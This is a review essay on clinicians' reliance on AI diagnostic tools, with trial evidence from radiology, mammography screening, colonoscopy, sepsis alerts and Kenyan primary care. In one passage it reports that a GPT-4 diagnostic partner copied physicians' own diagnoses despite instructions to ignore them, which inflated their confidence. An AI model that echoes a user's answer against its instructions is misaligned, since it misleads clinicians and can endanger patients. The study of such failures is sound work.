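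The trial can't show which nudge helped, because one group received both and the other received neither. The pituitary surgery experiment had the same limitation, since its reliability labels came with other explanations.

### Who answers first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, so a hospital could require clinicians to record their own answer before the software shows its advice. They can then compare the two, and they can't overlook a disagreement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

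Deferring to advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came early, but made little difference once physicians had formed a hypothesis. Requiring clinicians to answer before they see the advice may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This may partly explain why the German dermatologists, who always answered first, rejected so many useful corrections.

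Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They wrote detailed instructions that turned GPT-4 into a diagnostic partner without retraining the model. After the clinician and the AI had each analysed a case, the system could produce a table of their agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis. The clinician could then discuss the case with the AI.

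Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered without it, using their usual references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided whether to revise those answers. Two physicians who did not know the group assignments scored each case.

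| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before using AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders, seeing the AI's analysis first or answering first, improved on the physicians' unaided answers. The three-point difference between them could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (interval 1.1 to 16).

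This advantage doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians, so on these cases almost anything that made them defer more would have raised their scores. The researchers did not report separate results for right and wrong advice. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, usually by a single point. There is no such count for the physicians who saw the AI first, because they never recorded an unaided answer.

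When physicians answered first, the AI tended to copy their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group and found that all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers.

Of the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's recommendations, 97% said the recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. But the AI had partly copied their answers, so its agreement was weak evidence that they were right. A developer could probably avoid the copying by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the analysis until the physician has finished.

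The researchers credit the improvement to the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 found hardly any benefit. But about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. Physicians in this trial also had to paste in the whole case, which prevented the narrow questions that may have limited the earlier group. A group using ordinary GPT-4 under the same conditions would have shown how much the design contributed.

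People who answer before seeing AI advice may also take agreement as a reason to stop thinking. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams in a trivia tournament gave an answer and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. When a team's answer was wrong and one system's suggestion matched it, the rate of failing to adopt a correct suggestion rose to 64.5%. The players were not clinicians, but a surgeon who receives several AI opinions could be similarly tempted to choose the one that supports her own.

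### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let the clinician check how a tool reached its answer, but the heatmaps in the *JAMA* vignette trial did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions.

Written explanations can state the reasons for a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 short case descriptions with scans and asked them for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

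Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The plain diagnosis and the list of five diagnoses brought smaller gains (5.0 and 2.5 points) that were not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often radiologists' answers matched the AI's main diagnosis when it was wrong and when it was right. These rates are given as ranges below because they varied with whether the explanation was correct.

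| Format | Matched a wrong diagnosis | Matched a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |

The list did worse on both measures. The researchers suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else. A developer might still choose that format because physicians are used to working with such lists.

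In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning matched its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning mainly made them more likely to accept correct advice. The study concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but this is true only in comparison with a list of diagnoses. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which casts doubt on the idea that they were checking each step.

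Better advice probably produced part of the step-by-step group's gain. GPT-4's main diagnosis was right in 80% of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the plain format and 65% with the list. The groups therefore saw different mistakes, and only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong. The step-by-step group still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. But it had no significant advantage when they included only the cases in which GPT-4's answers and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format.

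Explanations can do more harm when readers know too little to question them. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which lay people judged skin conditions with AI advice. Written explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, but their accuracy fell by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians tend to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people and perhaps less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt it as their own.

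An explanation may be most useful when it points to something the reader can verify. In the trivia tournament, players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. A surgeon can check an explanation that names a visible landmark, but she has to look for the landmark herself.

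### Withholding uncertain output

A tool can also show an answer only when its confidence is above a threshold that the developer sets. The clinician works alone on the remaining cases and so can't follow bad advice from the tool.

Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and hides its answers in the 200 where it is least confident. If 60 of its 100 errors are among those 200, the remaining 800 answers are 95% accurate instead of 90%. But the tool has also hidden 140 right answers, so the hidden advice was right 70% of the time. A clinician who would get only 60% of those difficult cases right alone would have done better by following it. Whether to hide an answer should therefore depend on how well clinicians do without it, which a low confidence score doesn't measure.

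The best clinical evidence for withholding uncertain AI predictions is indirect. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues tended to become less accurate when they saw such predictions, so hiding them might have prevented some of that decline.

Withholding low-confidence answers works only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. When players and AI systems disagreed in the trivia tournament, choosing the answer with the higher confidence was hardly better than guessing. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A 90% threshold would have hidden the right answer and shown the wrong one. Gor and colleagues studied systems that competitors had built from general language models, so a medical tool with carefully tested probabilities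 might do much better.

A clinician may also take the absence of a mark to mean that nothing is wrong. A tool that hid its uncertain marks could therefore cause the same kind of omission that British mammography readers made when their tool missed a cancer. A display could reduce this risk by distinguishing "nothing found" from "unable to judge", although a surgeon might soon ignore the second message if it appeared often.

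### Training in AI's limits

Training aims to make clinicians check AI advice unprompted. The physicians described earlier, who had 20 hours of training, still scored about 14 points lower when the AI's advice was flawed. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the others, the average loss among those who consulted it was about 20 points.

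The physicians in the nudge trial had also trained in using AI, and their scores still improved when they saw a signal about the particular recommendation. Physicians who learn in a course that language models make mistakes still have to work out which answers are wrong.

Asking clinicians to think about how much they trust a tool isn't enough to improve their reliance on it. In the quasi-experimental study *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read medical histories and AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses. Those who went through a trust-calibration procedure were no more accurate than the others. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the researchers suggest that the procedure might have worked if it had warned them that they were trusting the AI too much.

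Medical students in a study by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, similarly did not seem to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful AI advice. They benefited most from AI when their own diagnostic accuracy was lowest. The researchers propose combining coursework on AI's limits with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion afterwards.

Some evidence from outside medicine supports practice with feedback. The trivia teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds they played with AI suggestions. They could also mute an AI system to stop it answering on its own, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the system had lost the team points. Players learned the right answer almost immediately, whereas a surgeon may not find out for months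 that a recommendation was wrong.

Training in AI's limits can't replace medical knowledge. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that attempts to reduce only bias have had inconsistent results. A junior surgeon who understands automation bias may still accept a misplaced AI outline because she doesn't recognise the anatomy underneath.

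### What regulators ask for

In the United States, whether a tool counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, explains how the agency interprets a law passed in 2016. Decision support software falls outside the device rules only if it meets four conditions:

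- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA treats software that reads mammograms as a medical device, however well its output is explained, and does the same for overlays that analyse surgical video. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a written record might not be a device. Oversight also depends on urgency. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for certain software that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from ordinary patient data, but it would still oversee the same software as a device if the prediction were for the next 24 hours.

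In its January revision, the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions that had helped determine whether software was merely supporting a professional, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm's summary, notes that the agency still warns about over-reliance, especially when time is short, and uses this to stress the need for independent review. The FDA seems to have kept its concern about automation bias but attached it mainly to the fourth condition.

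That condition requires developers to make review possible, not to show that clinicians will catch errors. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning could examine the basis for each diagnosis, but their own diagnoses still matched nearly a third of the wrong ones. The guidance is also non-binding, and none of the four conditions limits how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Once it applies, developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of this tendency. The experiments with trained physicians suggest that awareness alone won't prevent many errors. The article also has no matching requirement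 about clinicians who reject correct advice, so a hospital that responded with general warnings could reduce over-reliance but also lead clinicians to reject many of the tool's useful corrections.

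## What trials show about patient outcomes

Wrong advice from a tool harms a patient only if the clinician accepts it, everyone who handles the case afterwards misses the error, and the error is serious enough to cause injury. A pathologist may overturn a wrong diagnosis before treatment starts, and a patient whose minor infection is misdiagnosed usually recovers anyway. Most of the experiments described so far stop once the clinician has answered, so they can't show how many errors reach the patient.

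### From wrong advice to injury

In the earlier invented example, the clinician alone is right in 80% of 1,000 cases and the tool in 90%. Suppose that later checks catch half of all wrong decisions, and that one in ten of the remaining errors injures a patient. Working alone, the clinician makes 200 errors, of which 100 go uncaught and ten injure a patient.

| Per 1,000 patients | Errors, CORA rates | Injuries, CORA rates | Errors, dermatologists' rates | Injuries, dermatologists' rates |
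|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by the tool | 116 | 5.8 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Added by over-reliance | 28 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Left in place by under-reliance | 64 | 3.2 | 162 | 8.1 |
| Clinician and tool both wrong | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Total with the tool (last three rows above) | 112 | 5.6 | 193.5 | 9.7 |

At the CORA rates, the tool reduces injuries from 10 to 5.6, but 1.4 of those 5.6 happen to patients whom the clinician would have treated correctly without it. A trial would correctly report a benefit, but nobody could identify the patients the tool harmed, because the clinician never recorded what she would have done alone. At the dermatologists' rates, injuries barely fall, and under-reliance on the tool accounts for most of the remaining injuries.

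The example assumes that all errors are equally likely to cause injury, which may overstate the tool's benefit. A colleague who reviews the case and sees the same AI output may miss an error she would have caught without it. At the CORA rates, the benefit disappears if an error the tool adds is about four times as likely to injure a patient as one it prevents.

The closest thing to a count of harmful AI recommendations that end up in clinicians' notes comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In 2024, these clinicians could ask a language model to comment on their notes during a visit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records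 and judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes.

The panel also found 118 records in which a risk in the clinician's first notes was fully mitigated. Agweyu and colleagues report this as 12.1% of the 552 records that clinicians amended, but 12.1% of 552 is about 67. If only 67 of the 118 involved an amendment, the clear safety improvements clinicians made did not outnumber the harmful recommendations they let through.

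These are judgements about notes, so they don't show that anyone was hurt. Some of the 67 recommendations may also have matched what the clinician already planned. The 7.8% estimate also depends heavily on the reviewers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit in which Penda's own quality team found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. If 7.8% of cases had contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, unless the tool had changed.

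### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme, is large enough to show whether an AI tool's corrections outnumber the errors it adds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women screened in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI tool first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the AI's output as support.

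The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Screening either missed these cancers or took place before they were visible. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
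|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. The result is therefore good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but not evidence of a decrease. It is still impressive because the radiologists did 44% less reading.

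With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared as interval cancers, and even that difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms raises sensitivity but exposes a woman to treatment she didn't need. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. If radiologists mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, later screening rounds should find fewer of them.

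None of these outcomes measures how often radiologists accepted a false mark or overlooked a cancer that the tool had scored low. Among cancers that their tool missed, the British readers tested by Taib and colleagues failed to detect nearly half of those they would usually have found. A similar loss could have occurred in MASAI despite its good average result.

A rough calculation suggests that the AI could have caused some cancers to be missed while increasing the total number found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of the tool used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers in a Norwegian study. If the same held in Sweden, about 34 women in the AI group had a cancer that standard reading would have found but that the tool scored below 10. Only one radiologist read their mammograms.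 If the low score reduced detection as much as in the British study, the AI would have caused about 15 of these cancers to be missed. The AI group would still have had about 74 more cancers found than under standard reading.

The real number could be much lower than 15, since the British study was small and its researchers had picked cases on which the tool would often fail. But some women could be harmed even if the average improves, and the trial can't show which ones, because radiologists read each woman's mammogram under only one of the two systems.

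Other screening programmes have used AI differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the radiologists did not see the AI's result when they read the mammograms, so it couldn't bias their first judgement. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce the number of cancers found. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, a single radiologist read each mammogram, and cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the three studies but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

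MASAI's result therefore applies to one version of the software, used by Swedish radiologists under a rule that sent the most suspicious mammograms to two of them. A hospital that bought the same software but had only one radiologist read each mammogram couldn't assume it would get the same result.

### Polyps found and cancers prevented

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection tools mark possible growths on the live video. Researchers have tested these tools in dozens of randomised trials. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) review several of the trials in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*.

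| Trial | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLO-DETECT, 12 English hospitals | Patients with at least one adenoma found | 56.6% | 48.4% |
| Six centres, 3,059 people without symptoms | Patients with at least one adenoma found | 39.9% | 32.4% |
| GAIN | Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| TIMELY, people with Lynch syndrome | Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.64 | 0.64 |
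| Spanish screening programme | Patients with advanced neoplasia found | 34.8% | 34.6% |

AI tools clearly help doctors find more adenomas in some settings. The Spanish trial is the most relevant to cancer prevention because it measured detection of advanced neoplasia, which means cancers and the growths most likely to become cancer. In that trial, AI helped doctors find more small growths but did not improve detection of advanced neoplasia. AI also made no difference for people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, perhaps because doctors already examine these patients very carefully.

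A meta-analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 participants, cited by Baydili and colleagues, shows a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. With AI, the proportion of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose by about a fifth. Doctors did not find significantly more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also become cancer, and they removed more harmless tissue.

The trial's main result, a detection rate, also can't show how doctors responded to the marks, such as whether a doctor saw a polyp before the software marked it or dismissed a mark over a real adenoma. If a doctor removes harmless tissue because of a false mark, laboratory testing will reveal the mistake, but only after the patient has been exposed to a small risk of bleeding. An adenoma that both the software and the doctor miss may go undetected until the next colonoscopy, years later.

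Some doctors would like to use AI to classify very small polyps during the procedure and then discard them without sending them to the laboratory. This would save money but remove a check that catches errors. In one multicentre study, experienced endoscopists classified polyps correctly in 75.2% of cases and the AI in 71.6%. Even when the two agreed, they were right only 78.1% of the time.

Researchers still largely do not know whether detection tools prevent cancer. Baydili and colleagues conclude that evidence of fewer interval cancers or deaths is limited. Most of these trials compare what doctors find in a single procedure, but adenomas usually take years to become cancer.

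In research on stomach cancer, a promising result shrank in a larger trial. At one hospital, doctors examined each patient twice to see what the first examination had missed. AI reduced the miss rate for gastric neoplasms (cancers and growths that can precede them) from 27.3% to 6.1%. In a later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals, doctors found neoplasms in 1.42% of patients with AI and 1.25% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With AI, doctors left fewer areas uninspected, but the examinations took longer.

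### Sepsis alerts and other warnings

A sepsis alert is easier to connect to a patient's survival, because untreated sepsis can kill within days. Observational studies have found lower mortality among patients whose clinicians responded promptly to an alert. The prompt response may not explain the difference, because those patients may have had a better chance of surviving anyway.

Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. The signs are obvious in 600 of them, and 10% of those patients die. Another illness masks the signs in the other 400, and 20% of those die. Doctors respond promptly to 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the masked ones. Suppose also that the speed of the response does not affect anyone's survival.

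| | Obvious cases | Masked cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 480 | 120 | 72 | 12% |
| Late response | 120 | 280 | 68 | 17% |

In this example, mortality is five percentage points lower after a prompt response, even though responding promptly had no effect. A shortage of nurses could create the same pattern by delaying responses to alerts and making the rest of the patient's care worse. But if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, a prompt response will seem less useful than it is.

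Researchers can adjust for how ill patients were according to their records, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. Randomising the alert avoids this bias if researchers compare everyone in the two groups. The bias returns if they compare only the patients whose doctors acted, as in one analysis from the American blood-pressure trial.

Two randomised trials of warnings about general deterioration had opposite results. One tested CONCERN, which estimates risk partly from how nurses monitor and document a patient, since nurses often check someone more frequently when they are worried. In that trial, which covered 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose care teams received the warnings had a 35.6% lower risk of death and stays that were 11.2% shorter. Sarah Rossetti, who led the research, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate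 to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' expert input. The same software would probably give worse warnings in a hospital where nurses recorded fewer observations.

The second trial, *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,422 hospital stays on an 85-bed heart ward. A screen showed how each patient's estimated risk was changing, but staff did not have to respond in any particular way. The display made no difference to the main outcome, which counted events such as deaths, cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to intensive care. One possible explanation is that a display is too easy to ignore when no response is required, but the two trials also differed in their software, patients and size.

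Among patients who had such an event, those in the display group spent more hours free of events. This is weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because the display may have affected which patients had an event.

Alerts can also change patients' care without improving their outcomes. A study from one academic hospital, summarised in The Hospitalist, compared patients with risk scores just above and just below the alert threshold, who should be similar apart from the alert. Those above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation of care, such as a call to the rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care, but their mortality was no lower. The alert also started a joint review by a nurse and a physician, so the study tested the software and the review together. Some of the drop in escalations may have occurred because this review replaced a call to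 the rapid response team.

Studies with weaker comparisons have reported larger falls in mortality. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 American hospitals that used a commercial score to alert rapid response teams. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death, or 18% after researchers adjusted for patients' risk. The two groups of patients evidently differed, and adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals had recorded.

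### A warning from the electrocardiogram

A trial in Taiwan provides some of the best evidence that an AI warning can save lives. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied 15,965 patients treated by 39 physicians. The AI used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate each patient's risk of dying. The researchers randomly assigned individual patients to two groups, so the same physicians treated people in both. For patients in the intervention group, physicians received the AI's report, plus a warning if the AI classed the patient as high risk.

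*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction was concentrated among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose death rate was 31% lower in the intervention group than in the control group (confidence interval 10% to 47%). This pattern makes sense because physicians received no warnings about the other patients.

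It is less clear how the warnings worked. PH-KSP's *A large scale RCT study in Taiwan* reports that flagged patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. This shows that physicians responded to the warnings, but it doesn't show which treatments helped or how many correct warnings physicians dismissed. The warnings didn't recommend a treatment, so a physician who accepted a false warning would probably have ordered extra tests or monitoring. Such an error wastes resources and can lead to unnecessary procedures, but it is usually much less dangerous than cutting the wrong duct.

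In one trial, 0.2% of high-risk patients in the intervention group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group, a reduction of more than 90%. Few treatments for heart disease reduce deaths by nearly that much, so the true effect is probably smaller. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of the researchers have a financial interest in the system. Another team should repeat the trial in a different health system, where intensive care beds may be scarcer.

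The same review describes a second Taiwanese trial, in which AI searched the electrocardiograms of 43,234 patients for signs of a major heart attack. In the emergency department, the median time until doctors reopened the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. This is a process measure, but a fairly convincing one, because heart muscle dies while the artery stays blocked.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

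Penda's later studies examined more of the steps between a language model's advice and its effect on patients. Clinicians had to open the 2024 tool themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. For 2025, Penda built a version that ran in the background and checked the notes as the clinician completed each part. It showed a green tick if it detected no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but could reject the advice.

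Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this tool in a quality improvement study, not a randomised trial. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

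The reported figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% of visits with it. Yet among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors apparently made no difference that patients had noticed by then. Some may not have been errors, since two raters who judged the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained one (a kappa of 0.22 for treatment).

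The difference in how patients felt was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the call. Patient satisfaction may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medicine (7.9% versus 12.3%). If a tool persuades a clinician not to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may buy one at a pharmacy.

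At first, 35% to 40% of visits in the study ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then made the software more reliable and began actively supporting and monitoring clinicians and offering them incentives. The proportion fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the early period, which could have been due to chance, and 12.7% in the later one. The same language model therefore seems to have been much more effective after Penda changed the software around it and how clinicians used it.

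Raters still found a treatment error in about a third of the visits in which the tool's final response on treatment was a green tick. A clinician who took the tick as proof that the plan was safe could have made an error of omission.

During the study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of those seven cases, the tool's alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One patient, an infant with low oxygen levels, died. The tool had produced several red alerts, but alerts did not always display properly at that stage, so it is unclear whether the clinician ignored them, which would be under-reliance, or never saw them.

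Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the reports depend on someone noticing a problem and suspecting that the care caused it. It can also be very hard to establish afterwards what part the software played, as with the injury reports about the TruDi system.

### The randomised trial

The randomised trial that followed had a less favourable result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool (102 patients) and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not (94).

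The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The uneven spread of the groups across clinics may explain this difference. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where a larger share of patients had the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

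The trial also measured how much clinicians relied on the tool. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, most of the unjustified decisions were presumably failures to follow it fully. Under-reliance may therefore partly explain why the tool did not help patients more. Penda's clinics also had fairly high standards already, which left less room for improvement.

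Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract but acknowledge in their discussion that the trial could not rule out rare harms. Thirty-one patients died or were hospitalized, 14 with the tool and 17 without it, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. With so few events, the tool could have made them considerably more or less common (the interval for the odds runs from 70% lower to 94% higher). The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

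The tool may have affected individual patients even if its average effect was null. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and, after the tool had checked her work, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have sent the child home without the tool. She may be right, but this is a guess, and clinicians are less likely to notice or recount cases in which the tool misled them.

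### Better notes or better care

The Kenyan trial did find clear improvements in the notes. Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. These ratings don't establish that care improved, because reviewers who have only the notes can't see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. In the earlier Penda study, clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made their reasoning look more thorough than it was.

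Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this in 660 patient visits at two Nigerian clinics (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers examined each patient and wrote a plan, received comments from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later compared the health worker's plans from before and after the comments without being told which was which, but a labeling error left only 491 visits for this comparison.

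After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and their diagnoses in 41%, and nearly all of them found the advice helpful. Outside doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the advice, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

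The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They chose recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. This casts doubt on the common assumption that a human reviewer will filter out bad advice, although these health workers had less training than Kenyan clinical officers, and a local physician's plan is not always the best one. Patients' outcomes can't show whether the health workers chose well, because the physicians treated everyone without using the model's advice.

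## Clinicians' skill after months of use

The trials described so far can't show how months of working with a tool change what clinicians can do without it, because they compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. Deskilling is the loss of skill through reliance on automation. The most direct evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, where researchers can measure how often doctors find adenomas with the software on and off.

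### How help could weaken a skill

Finding adenomas takes practice, and doctors get less of it if software marks most adenomas first. They may also search less. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a possible cause of deskilling. Doctors used to waiting for the software's marks might keep that habit when working without it.

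People also learn by discovering their mistakes. A trainee who overlooks a polyp learns what she missed when her supervisor points it out. If the software marks the polyp before she has finished looking, she never finds out whether she would have seen it.

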